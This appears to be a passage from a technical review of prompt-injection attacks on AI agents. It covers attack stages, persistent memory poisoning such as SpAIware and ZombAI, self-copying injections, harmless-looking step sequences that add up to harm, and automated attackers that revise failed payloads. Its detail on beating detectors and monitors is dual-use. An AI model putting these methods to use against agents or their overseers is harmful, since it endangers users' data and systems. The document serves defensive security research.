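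Making evasion a separate stage is harder to justify. An attacker has to disguise a payload before planting it, yet the LPCI lifecycle puts obfuscation fifth, after the payload has run and persisted. Brodt and colleagues treat evasion as possible at any stage, which fits the attacks better. The original lifecycle also puts the trigger before persistence. That order suits an attack that runs once and then persists, but a delayed payload has to survive until its trigger arrives. Atta and colleagues also give a shorter sequence (injection, storage, trigger, execution) that has the right order for a delayed payload, as does the rearranged version.

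The promptware kill chain has no stage for trace tampering, in which the attack tries to clean up the agent's logs. Trace tampering belongs in a test plan because many automated judges use the agent's record of the run to determine what happened. The LPCI lifecycle, in turn, has no stage for lateral movement or command and control.

Atta and colleagues ran 1,700 tests on five models, and nearly half of the payloads executed on the weakest model. That rate doesn't show at which stage the other attempts failed.

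### Counting stages in 36 incidents

Brodt and colleagues applied their stages to incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table of results shows 22 attacks with four or more stages, which is closer to the figure in the abstract (at least 21) than the one in the introduction (at least 15).

| Period | Incidents | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
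| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

A recount of the individual entries also gives 22. Fifteen is the count for the last period alone, which probably explains the figure in the introduction. The abstract's figure is one too low. No attack had more than five stages.

Attacks in the set got longer, from an average of 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 after that. However, most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the set contains only three incidents from 2023. The share of attacks with at least four stages rose from 7 in 12 in 2024 to 15 in 21 after that, a difference that could easily be chance.

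The totals also depend on how generously stages are counted. Brodt and colleagues count an email or document as persistent if the application may retrieve it again, even if the attacker did nothing further to keep it there. Without that rule, five of the 22 would drop to three stages.

The bigger problem is that Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations. Twelve of the 36 are the work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Three more come from papers co-written by Ben Nassi, who is also an author of the kill chain, and all three have five stages. Researchers have good reason to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones, so published chains would tend to lengthen even if criminals' attacks stayed the same. The set's first case of real financial loss, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, had three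 stages.

The set shows that production systems have allowed chains of four and five stages. It doesn't show how common such chains are, because researchers don't know how many attacks the sample was drawn from. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) started from a known total in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page per 100,000 addresses. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the instructions. But planting text is only the beginning of an attack, and nobody has a comparable count for the later stages.

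### Multiplying the probabilities of the stages

If an attack needs every stage to work, it is natural to multiply. Huang and colleagues write the probability that an LPCI attack succeeds as

P(success) = P(inject) × P(persist) × P(trigger) × P(execute) × P(evade).

In a shorter chain, a payload might have a 0.9 chance of entering the agent's context, a 0.6 chance of reaching its memory and a 0.5 chance of producing the harmful action later. The whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. Long chains are likely to fail under this model, since even five stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 33% of the time.

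The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Out of 100 payloads, 90 get in, 60% of those (54) reach memory, and half of the ones that reach memory (27) cause harm. Each rate applies only to payloads that passed the previous step, but Huang and colleagues state this condition only for execution, which they define as the chance that the payload runs "when triggered".

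Suppose a tester measures each stage separately on the same 100 payloads, placing each payload by hand where the stage begins. 90 pass the first test, 60 the second and 50 the third. If the 50 that pass the third test also pass the other two, the true success rate of the chain is 0.5. If no payload fails more than one test, then 10 + 40 + 50 = 100 payloads fail somewhere and the true rate is zero. The separate rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 are therefore compatible with any true rate from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.27, which is the true rate if the stages are independent.

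Wording that helps an attack at one stage can hurt it at another. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) studies systems that search a document collection, rerank the results and pass only the top few to the model. Text added to a document to influence the model can weaken the document's match to the user's query, so the document may never reach the model. Tests that give the document directly to the model skip search and reranking, so they don't measure whether it would have got through those stages.

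*LLMail-Inject* (2025) provides the clearest measurements. It reports on a public competition in which attackers tried to make a defended email assistant send a particular email. In the first phase, fewer submissions remained at each step, as follows.

| Point reached | Submissions | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | – |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 | 98% |
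| Detectors missed it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct destination | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

These shares are conditional, so multiplying them gives the right answer, an attack success rate of 0.8% of submissions.

The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with emails the detectors caught. About 12% of these produced the full harmful action, compared with 1.7% of those the detectors missed. Wording strong enough to influence the model evidently tended to alert the detectors too. Ignoring this connection leads to an overestimate of how many emails both escaped detection and worked on the model. Half of the emails escaped detection and 6.7% of all retrieved emails worked, and multiplying the two gives 3.3%, four times the true figure.

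Assuming that failures are independent can also make a defence look better than it is. Huang and colleagues make this assumption when they derive a limit on an attacker's success by multiplying the chances that each of several security layers misses the attack. The competition's organisers replayed 25,323 attacks against several detectors. A text classifier missed 39.6% of them, and two versions of TaskTracker, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, missed 23.9% and 11.9%. If the three failed independently, 1.1% of the attacks would get past all of them. In fact 4.4% did, presumably because the two versions of TaskTracker tend to miss the same attacks.

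### Harm from steps that look harmless

The stages so far all follow from one planted instruction. An attacker can also split a goal into harmless-looking steps, as in some of AgentLAB's tests. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original, which is now a duplicate, and later to clear out old archive files. Each request is routine, but together they destroy the document.

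STAC automates the search for such sequences. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm, and another runs the calls in the test environment to check that they work. A third writes innocent-looking requests that would lead to the early calls. STAC then gives the target agent a conversation in which those calls have already happened, and an attacker model has up to three turns to get the target to make the final call. Over 483 cases, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents, all of which used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1.

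In the product model, this 91.2% is the probability that the last stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. It is not the success rate of the whole chain, since the agents never had the chance to refuse the early steps. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could forge such a history, for example through a stolen account, in which case the figure would apply directly.

In a comparison on 390 of the cases, a single request for the final action, with no history, succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full method. The final request was therefore often enough by itself, and the harmless-looking steps before it raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points.

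On real file and browser tools, where the attacker could no longer see the environment in advance, the full method succeeded in 35.5% of cases and improvised attacks in 12.5%. The comparison covered only 32 tasks, but preparing the chain of steps in advance again seems to help. In every version, the attacker is a user typing requests. Li and colleagues leave indirect injection for later work.

Splitting the harm across several actions makes an attack harder to stop with any safeguard that examines one action at a time. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the consequences of each tool call against the whole conversation. This cut the attack's success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back at 86.7%.

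*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) finds a related difficulty with planted instructions in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In its 479 reviewed attacks, the agent could finish the user's real task while the planted instruction passed through files, memory or the work of sub-agents towards a harmful action. Each run mixed normal steps with steps that advanced the attack. Confirming afterwards that an attack had taken place didn't establish at which action a monitor would have had enough evidence to step in. The paper therefore judges each pending action on what was known when the agent was about to take it.

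### What a defender learns from the point of failure

A defender who knows the stage at which an attack chain failed can tell which safeguard stopped it and how much the defence depends on that safeguard. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in assistants and measured how often the assistant stored the memory, how often a later session retrieved it and how often the assistant then acted on it. The figures below are for memories meant to influence tool use, when the later request was on a related subject.

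| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The separate rates show that almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's protection came from refusing to store the memory. An end-to-end test would show only that the model was nearly immune. If an attacker found another way to write to the model's memory store, the model would still act on most of what it retrieved.

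A standard test would have missed this, because a chain that breaks early leaves the later stages untested. Claude accepted too few memories for Pulipaka and colleagues to measure what happened next, so they planted memories directly to test the later stages. This is a sensible way to find hidden weaknesses, but the rates for those stages also cover memories that Claude would have rejected, so they report the success of the complete chain separately.

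An attack may also become visible at a different stage from the one where it entered. In the literature that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed, a poisoned memory typically enters through a query or a memory write, shows up at retrieval and changes the agent's actions several turns later. A developer who fixed only the final action would leave the poisoned entry in place for the next session.

*T-MAP* (2026), an automated attack tool for agents that use several kinds of software tools, sorts runs by whether the agent refused, made tool calls that failed, completed part of the harm or completed all of it. On average, 57.8% of T-MAP's best attacks achieved the full harm, and the agent refused 12.5%. In the remaining 30% or so, the agent started to comply but then hit an error or stopped short. A pass-or-fail score would group these runs with the refusals, although a failed tool call is much weaker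 protection than a refusal.

Stage counts can also show that a safeguard is more effective than its overall detection rate suggests. The detectors in the email competition caught only about half of the attack emails, but those included 21,400 of the 24,400 (88%) that would otherwise have succeeded. This result may not hold for new attacks, because attackers who learn what the detectors catch will write differently.

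*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) recommends separate defences for the early and late stages of an email attack, one to recognise hostile intent and another to check the details of a tool call. When moved from one phase of the data to the next, its classifiers had trouble predicting which emails would get past the defences. In predicting whether a tool call would go to the attacker's chosen address, the classifier scored 0.63 on a measure that corrects for how common that outcome is, where 0.5 is chance. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.94 out of 1, but F1 can be high merely because the outcome is common. The recommendation is still reasonable, since software can check an address against an approved list without predicting anything.

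Brodt and colleagues argue that defenders should assume initial access will succeed and concentrate on breaking the attack chain afterwards. Their review found plenty of work on injection and jailbreaking but few defences for the later stages, with only three kinds of countermeasure each for lateral movement and for command and control, and none for reconnaissance.

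## How injected instructions persist across steps and sessions

In a simple chatbot, an injected instruction disappears when the conversation ends. An attacker who wants a lasting effect must inject it again each time or leave it somewhere the agent will read again. Brodt and colleagues found persistence of this kind in 17 of their 36 incidents and classify it by what causes the agent to read the text again.

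In *retrieval-dependent persistence*, the injected text stays in a source that the application searches, such as a mailbox, document store or calendar, and has no effect until a query fetches it. A poisoned document about travel expenses will probably come up when someone asks about expenses, but not when they ask about holiday dates. In *retrieval-independent persistence*, the text sits in memory that the application loads into every conversation, such as "saved information" in Gemini or "memories" in ChatGPT.

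The other two forms are rarer, with one incident each. Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, persisted only within a session. AgentHopper, a December 2025 worm that targeted coding assistants, kept its instructions in a Git repository (the shared store of a project's files) and spread through Git.

| Form of persistence | Where the text stays | What brings it back | Incidents (of 17) |
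|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-dependent | Emails, documents, calendar entries, tickets | A query that fetches it | 9 |
| Retrieval-independent | Memory loaded into every conversation | Any new conversation | 6 |
| Session | The current conversation | The next turn | 1 |
| Repository | A project's shared files | An agent working on the project | 1 |

Where injected text is stored affects how hard it is to remove. A user can end a session or delete a saved memory, but deleting the text from a poisoned repository leaves it in other people's copies and in the old file versions that Git keeps.

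Brodt and colleagues write that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation, while retrieval-dependent persistence makes it probabilistic. The guarantee covers only the return of the text, which the agent may still ignore. They also distinguish the two forms partly by location, associating the retrieval-dependent form with outside sources and the retrieval-independent form with the application's own memory. But many agents store memories in a searchable database, where a poisoned entry is internal and still needs a suitable query to retrieve it. Most research on memory poisoning tests this arrangement, so its results mainly concern retrieval-dependent persistence.

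### Morris II, SpAIware and ZombAI

The first incident in Brodt and colleagues' set to involve persistence was Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024 named after the Morris internet worm of 1988. None of the set's three incidents from 2023 involved it. Morris II targeted email assistants that search a user's old messages for relevant material. The hostile text arrived in an email and stayed in the mailbox. When an assistant retrieved the email, it followed the text's instructions to leak data or send spam, and to copy the text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants could pick it up.

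SpAIware, an attack from September 2024, planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory when ChatGPT read a web page containing it. The application then added the instruction to every later conversation, so data kept leaking to the attacker after a single visit to the page. A similar attack in August 2025 targeted the coding assistant Windsurf through source code.

In October 2024, the ZombAI demonstration added remote control. The memory it planted told ChatGPT to keep fetching new instructions from GitHub, where the attacker could change them at any time. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first command-and-control channel to run through the language model itself. (ZombAIs, a demonstration from the same month with almost the same name, got Claude's computer-use feature to run ordinary malware and involved no persistence in the agent.)

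ZombAI is also harder to detect by inspecting memory. Someone who read the entry SpAIware planted could see what it was for, but ZombAI's entry pointed to a place where instructions would appear, and the harmful ones might not have been there yet.

### Storage, retrieval and action

A persistent attack succeeds only if the agent stores the injected text, the text returns later and the agent acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls these steps writing, retrieval and utilisation, and sets a criterion for each. Agents often summarise or filter what they read before saving it, so writing succeeds if the memory keeps the meaning the attack needs, even in different words. A tester who searched the memory for the exact payload would miss a paraphrase. Retrieval succeeds if a later query on the target subject returns a memory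 derived from the payload. Utilisation succeeds only if the agent's observable behaviour changes, such as its answer, plan or choice of tool.

Each step needs its own rate, because an overall figure would have hidden that almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's protection came from the storage step. A retrieval rate may be low only because the later queries were about something else, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good protection.

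Unfortunately, the names of the rates vary between papers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of test cases in which the instruction reaches memory. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of those cases in which the agent's behaviour later changes. Suppose a tester tries 200 payloads, the agent stores 160, and 40 of those later affect what it does. The two rates are

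160 / 200 = 80% and 40 / 160 = 25%,

and their product, 20%, is the success rate of the whole attack (40 of 200). A reader who took "attack success rate" in its usual sense would think the attack four times as effective as it was. The second rate also combines retrieval with action, so it can't distinguish a memory that never came back from one that the agent read and ignored.

The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses "retrieval success rate" to measure only retrieval. The rate is the share of all sessions after the poisoning session in which the memory system returns at least one poisoned item. This includes items that arrive through links from other memories, which a check of the main search results would miss. *MemoryGraft* (2025), which plants false records of past successes for the agent to imitate, instead measures the share of all retrieved items that come from the attacker.

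These two measures can differ greatly. Suppose an agent runs 20 later sessions with one query each, retrieves five memories per query, and 20 of the 100 retrieved memories are poisoned. *MemoryGraft*'s measure is 20% however the poisoned memories are spread across queries. *MemoryDojo*'s measure is 100% if each query returns one poisoned memory, but 20% if four queries return only poisoned memories and the other sixteen return none. The first case exposes the agent more often, but in the second, the agent has no clean memories to weigh against the poisoned ones in the four affected queries.

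### How often stored text leads to action

Agents store poisoned text much more readily than they act on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) ran an attack called GhostWriter against several designs of memory agent, each paired with four language models. In the first phase the attack tried to get an entry into memory, and in the second a harmless request served as the trigger. Storage succeeded 98% of the time on average. Retrieval averaged about 94% with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the agents acted on what they retrieved 60% of the time on average across all the models. (Multiplying the three averages would not give the success rate of the whole attack, because the retrieval figure covers only two of the four models.)

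Only Mem0 and ExpeL stored less than 100% of the payloads. Both transform text before saving it, so they sometimes lose the payload. This seems to be a side effect of their design and a weak protection, since ExpeL was very vulnerable in the study's prompt-injection tests.

An agent can store poisoned memories but rarely act on them. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an attacker tried to get an agent to use the wrong ID. When the agent retrieved only three memories per query, it stored about 99% of the poisoned entries, yet the attack hardly ever succeeded. The agent already had correct examples in memory, and with so few memories retrieved at a time, these examples continued to determine its answers. The attack succeeded more often as the number of retrieved memories increased to ten.

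Existing memories can also make it harder to inject malicious ones. When GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, started with correct and relevant memories, the share of injections stored in memory fell to 25%. A test that starts with an empty memory will therefore tend to exaggerate the danger to an agent with a long history of ordinary use. Such a test may be about right for a new user's agent, which has few memories.

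Pulipaka and colleagues varied how the assistant received its stored memories. In one setting, a separate memory manager chose which ones to load. In another, a search picked those closest in meaning to the request. In a third, the assistant received all of them, much as in retrieval-independent persistence. The table gives the success rate of the whole attack for two sets of poisoned memories.

| Poisoned memories and later request | Memory manager | Search by meaning | All memories loaded |
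|---|---|---|---|
| First set, related request | 73.9% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Second set, related request | 66.0% | 69.9% | 68.0% |
| Second set, unrelated request | 5.0% | 27.5% | – |

When the later request was on a related subject, loading every memory helped the attacker only slightly in the first set and not clearly in the second, because the other two methods usually found the poisoned memory anyway. The retrieval method mattered much more when the request was unrelated. Search by meaning still returned the poisoned memory every time, so the drop from 69.9% to 27.5% probably came from assistants that received the memory but didn't apply it. A more selective retrieval method lowered the rate further, to 5.0%.

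Rewording the attack made almost no difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues also counted a case as a success if any of a family of attacks worked, the first set's rate rose from 73.9% to 74.0% with the memory manager and from 80.0% to 81.0% with everything loaded. If one version failed on a case, the others usually failed too.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without special defences. The agents got 91% to 97% of clean tasks right, but poisoned memories corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Corruption was consistently more common when the poison came from a tool's output or another agent than when it came from the user. Testers often type their payloads into the chat because that is easiest, but this result suggests that they would underestimate the risk by doing so.

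### Delayed activation

A delayed payload, as in LPCI, might wait for a date, a subject that comes up in conversation or another message from the user. Whether an instruction persists is separate from when it takes effect. A saved memory can act in the next conversation, and a delayed instruction can wait a single turn without entering long-term memory. In practice, delay and persistence often go together, because an instruction that waits a week has to be stored somewhere.

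Brodt and colleagues describe delay as a way around a particular defence. Some applications make the agent commit to a fixed plan before it reads untrusted content. An injected instruction to act at once will fail because the action isn't in the plan. But a conditional instruction can remain in the conversation until the user's next message, when the agent makes a new plan with the attacker's text already in its context. Delay also makes the attack harder to trace. If an assistant forwards a file on Friday because of a web page it read on Monday, neither the user nor a monitor that examines only Friday's session will find the page.

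A test that resets the agent after every prompt will miss injected instructions that wait for a later condition. The agent reads the instruction, does nothing unusual and finishes its task. The test then records a failed attack, as it would if the agent had rejected the instruction, and wipes the agent's memory before the condition can arise.

Testers need to reset the agent so that one payload doesn't affect the results for the next, but they can do this between scenarios rather than between prompts. Within each scenario, they can keep the agent's memory intact while they run several ordinary sessions. Running the same sessions without the payload also helps them find out whether the agent would have taken the suspicious action anyway.

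Waiting for the condition to arise can take a long time. If it arises independently in each session with probability q, the chance that it arises at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5%, ten sessions give only a 40% chance of observing it. A tester who wrote the payload knows the condition and can bring it about deliberately, as GhostWriter's second phase does with its harmless request. However, the resulting rate applies only once the condition has been met and does not measure how often real users would meet it.

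### Injections that copy themselves

An agent that obeys a poisoned memory entry may write down what it did, and the new entry may contain the injected instructions. *MemoryDojo* therefore distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry is retrieved again, from propagation, in which a later session creates a new poisoned entry or adds the instructions to a clean one. Deleting the original entry stops persistence but not propagation, so a test that tracked only that entry could report that the instructions were gone when several copies remained.

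Copies of an injected instruction can also leave the agent. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the injections got an agent to act for the attacker and to repeat the injected text in its own output, such as an email or a file. The discovery dates from 27 June and came out of work with GPT-Red, an attacker model that, according to OpenAI, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

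In the simplest case, a user asked the agent to answer an email about a training session. Text in the email made the agent reply in another language and copy the whole message, including the injection, into its reply. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third, an agent removed a security scan from a software build script. In the most elaborate case, a series of Slack messages led an agent away from its task step by step, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

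According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI sought this replication by giving the attacker model the explicit aim of getting the injection repeated on a public channel. A model in the style of GPT-Red, built on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks, which worked on targets also based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding software, found the Slack attack against a target that was also GPT-5.5. Cross credits all of these attacks to GPT-Red, but GPT-Red itself did not find every one.

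Morris II copied itself between email assistants more than two years before OpenAI presented this type of attack as new, and Brodt and colleagues list three more self-spreading attacks between Morris II and January 2026. The new element is that an automated attacker found working examples once it had replication as a goal, including against a recent model.

OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and its published examples show one agent reproducing the injected text, but not whether the text would keep spreading from agent to agent. If each infected message reaches n other agents on average, and each of these copies the text onwards with probability p, the number of infected messages grows only while n × p is greater than 1. A reply to one person reaches at most about one agent, so an attack that sometimes fails would tend to die out. A post in a busy channel could reach dozens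 of agents, so the attack might spread even if p is only 5%. To estimate p, a tester would have to run a second agent on the first one's output and check whether it passes the text on.

### Defences that act on memory

A developer can review what goes into memory, record where each entry came from, or delete entries after a set time. *MemPoison* compares several defences of the first two kinds. Without a defence, memory was corrupted in between 55% and 67% of cases. Reviewing every write with a language model appears to have reduced this to about 18%. Checking new entries for consistency as the agent writes them brought it to about 20%, and sanitising memories to about 27%. Considering the source's reliability at retrieval hardly helped, leaving corruption at about 52%.

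These defences seem to have had little effect on ordinary performance, since accuracy on clean tasks stayed between 93% and 94% with all four, within the range for undefended agents. However, using a language model to review each write adds a model call whenever the agent saves something, and a cautious filter will sometimes discard a preference the user wanted kept. Even the best of the four defences let through nearly one attack in five.

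Recording sources may still be useful despite the poor result for source reliability. A reliability score helps only if the poison comes from a source with a low score, and *MemPoison* found the most corruption from tools and other agents, which a developer may have chosen to trust. The record can also be misleading. When an agent saves its own summary of a web page, a simple system may list the agent as the source.

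Recording sources is probably more useful for cleaning up afterwards. If someone discovers that a page was hostile, the developer can delete every memory that came from it. For this to work with the copies that *MemoryDojo* calls propagation, each new entry has to inherit the sources of all the memories the agent had read when it wrote the entry. Over many sessions, large parts of the memory could end up with at least one doubtful source, and the developer would have to either delete many useful memories or keep some poisoned ones.

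Expiry dates on memory entries limit how long a planted instruction can stay stored, but they also remove useful facts on the same schedule. They don't prevent an attack that happens before the entry expires, and an instruction can outlast its expiry date if the agent copies it into a new entry. With a 30-day limit, an entry that the agent rewrites on day 20 will last until day 50, unless the new version keeps the old date.

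Another option is to retrieve fewer memories. Retrieving only three per query nearly eliminated successful attacks in the experiment, but this reduces the influence of every memory, so the agent also benefits less from the correct ones. The protection also depends on correct entries outnumbering poisoned ones.

Other safeguards apply to what the agent does after the text has come back. For attacks that copy themselves, Cross recommends checking that one agent's output fits a fixed format before another agent reads it, and requiring a person's approval before an agent sends bulk messages or overwrites shared repositories. Cross gives no figures for how well these work, and notes that monitoring, format checks and human approval all cost money to build and run. Approval for bulk messages would have missed OpenAI's simplest example, in which the agent sent one reply to one person. Catching it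 would require the user to approve every email, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant send them.

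## How automated attackers revise a failed attempt

A first attempt against a current agent usually fails, as AgentDojo's fixed payload did. A tester learns little from one failure, because a different payload might have worked. Automated tools therefore make repeated attempts, and most base each new one on the results of earlier ones.

### The revision loop

Nearly every tool follows the same loop. The attacker model proposes a payload, and the tool runs the agent with it. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives some information about the result and writes another payload. The loop stops at the first success or when the attempt budget runs out.

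Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, write the attacker's history before attempt j as

H = {(p, o, r, a) for every attempt before j},

where p is the payload, o is whatever the attacker could observe of the agent's behaviour, r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a is the attacker model's own analysis of what happened. Without this history, every attempt is a fresh guess. With it, the attacker model can avoid repeating itself and can aim the next payload at the suspected cause of the failure.

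Stopping at the first success saves money, but the tester then knows only one way to break that scenario. Damianakis and Psounis let researchers continue until the budget is spent.

A revised attack must also test the same thing as the original. An attacker model could raise its success rate by replacing a harmful goal with a milder one that the agent will carry out. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by requiring each revision to keep the original risk, intent and expected sequence of tool calls. AUTOPI discards any payload that has a placeholder where the goal should be, and the benchmark's own program checks for the original goal every time.

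### What a failed attempt can reveal

Tools differ most in what the attacker sees after a failure. Each kind of feedback implies a different attacker in the real world.

| Feedback | What it helps the attacker work out | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes across many users | Which payload works more often | Someone who profits from each success and can count them |
| Success or failure in each scenario | Which user requests a payload fails on | A tester, or an attacker with a single victim |
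| The agent's final reply | Whether the agent refused or ignored the payload | Someone with their own account on the service |
| A record of tool calls | How far the attack got before it stopped | Someone running a copy of the agent |
| Output probabilities or a defence's internal scores | Whether a failure was a near miss | Usually the developer |

The difference between the first and last rows is easiest to see in the mathematics. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind tests its models for leaks of private data. The attacker looks for one payload x that works on many users, so it tries x on N invented conversations that contain made-up secrets. With black-box access, it tries to minimise the share of failures:

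L(x) = (number of conversations in which x fails) / N.

A payload that works in 3 of 20 conversations has a loss of 0.85, and one that works in 6 has a loss of 0.70, so the attacker keeps the second. But two payloads that fail in all 20 look identical, even if one of them nearly worked. With grey-box access, the attacker can estimate the probability pᵢ that the model makes the harmful tool call in conversation i, and can minimise

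L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ.

If the probability is 1% in every conversation for one payload and 10% for a second, the losses are 4.6 and 2.3. The attacker can therefore tell that the second payload is closer to working before either has succeeded. Shi and colleagues consider access to the probabilities realistic because outsiders can often approximate them indirectly.

*AutoDojo* gives its attacker only a count of successes, on the reasoning that someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive but can't see failed attempts. The attacker also doesn't know what each user asked for, so one payload has to work across several requests.

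PIMiner, built by Wang and colleagues, receives the agent's output at every step while it prepares, but during the test it receives only the final output and whether the attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues argue that a real attacker could prepare the same way, since several popular coding agents are open source and anyone can rehearse on a copy. AUTOPI reads the record of tool calls throughout. A success rate measured with that access is better evidence of whether a weakness exists than of how easily an outsider could find it.

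More feedback doesn't always make an attacker stronger. *AutoDojo* tested this on GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, a classifier that removes sentences that look like injections. When the attacker model received only the count of successes, the attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. When it also received the reasons for each failure and the classifier's scores, the rate fell to 23.4%. The attacker model had focused on getting past the classifier and wrote payloads that the agent was less likely to follow. The same tradeoff appeared in the LLMail-Inject competition, where emails that escaped the detectors were also less likely to work. The drop in *AutoDojo* is only about 18 of 389 cases, and the experiment was not repeated, so it may be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that developers can't rely on giving the attacker more information to make a test stricter.

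### Refinement by a language model

The simplest tools prompt a language model to read the history of earlier attempts and write a better payload. Most of them descend from PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues designed to jailbreak chatbots in about twenty queries. PAIR needs no training and no access to the target's weights. Its main weakness, according to Wang and colleagues, is that it starts over in every scenario, so nothing it learns from attacking one email carries over to the next.

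Wang and colleagues cite results for PAIR on InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. PAIR, which revises its failed attempts, succeeded in 24% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, while fixed payloads succeeded in at most 3%. Against GPT-5-nano, a stronger model, PAIR succeeded in only 1% of cases.

Google DeepMind's suite, which Shi and colleagues described in 2025, runs several adaptive methods continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. They include Actor Critic, Beam Search, Linear Generation and TAP, which follows several lines of revision at once as branches of a tree. After optimising a payload on the invented conversations, the suite measures its success on new ones, because a payload can be tuned so closely to the first set that it works nowhere else.

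Small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well against Google DeepMind's fixed test set. Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they follow the attacker's instructions better too. They tested the models without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so the attack success rates don't carry over directly to deployed versions of Gemini.

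*AutoDojo* builds on PAIR and is cheaper to run. It starts from published attacks and keeps a ranked list of the payloads tried so far, with the number of successes for each. In each of six rounds, the attacker model diagnoses why the payloads scored as they did and then writes one new payload. The table shows the share of attack cases that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with different defences.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed payload | AutoDojo |
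|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan made from the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Checks where the values in each tool call came from | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fixed payload did better against the undefended model because AutoDojo has to return a new payload, even when one of its starting payloads worked better. A real attacker would use the better one. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent finished only 26.3% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 66.7% without a defence.

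PIGuard failed most often when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The attack then succeeded in 13 of 24 cases, compared with 22 of 127 when the user had specified the task fully. When the agent takes its tasks from a document, the payload can look like one more item of ordinary data, so a filter that searches for instructions would not detect it.

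Most of AutoDojo's success came early. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Changing the attacker model also made little difference, with three models scoring between 24.9% and 28.0%. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that the attacker model's ability was critical, particularly for payloads meant to work across many tasks. Zhou and colleagues also found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded more often against a GPT-5-based agent when it reasoned before writing (25.5% versus 17.6%). These results are compatible if extra ability helps only up to a point, because AutoDojo compared only fairly strong models.

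### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods keep a population of attacks, alter or combine them, and retain the ones that do best. These tools use language models to make the changes, so a mutation is a meaningful rewrite rather than a random edit.

*T-MAP* keeps the best attack found so far in each cell of a 64-cell grid, with one cell for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. To fill or improve a cell, it analyses why an attack in another cell worked and why the current one failed, and uses both analyses to write a new attack. It also records which tool calls have followed which, and how often each transition worked. The attacks are direct requests from a malicious user, so the results don't measure indirect injection.

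The experiments compared T-MAP with four simpler methods. The first made one attempt per cell, while the other three, like T-MAP, had 300 attempts per environment. The last column shows the share of cells in which the best attack caused the full intended harm, averaged over five environments with GPT-5-mini as the target.

| Method | Uses a record of the run | Learns from other cells | Full harm |
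|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt per cell | No | No | 1.9% |
| Repeated independent attempts | No | No | 10.0% |
| Refinement within one cell | Yes | No | 15.6% |
| Ordinary evolution | No | Yes | 32.5% |
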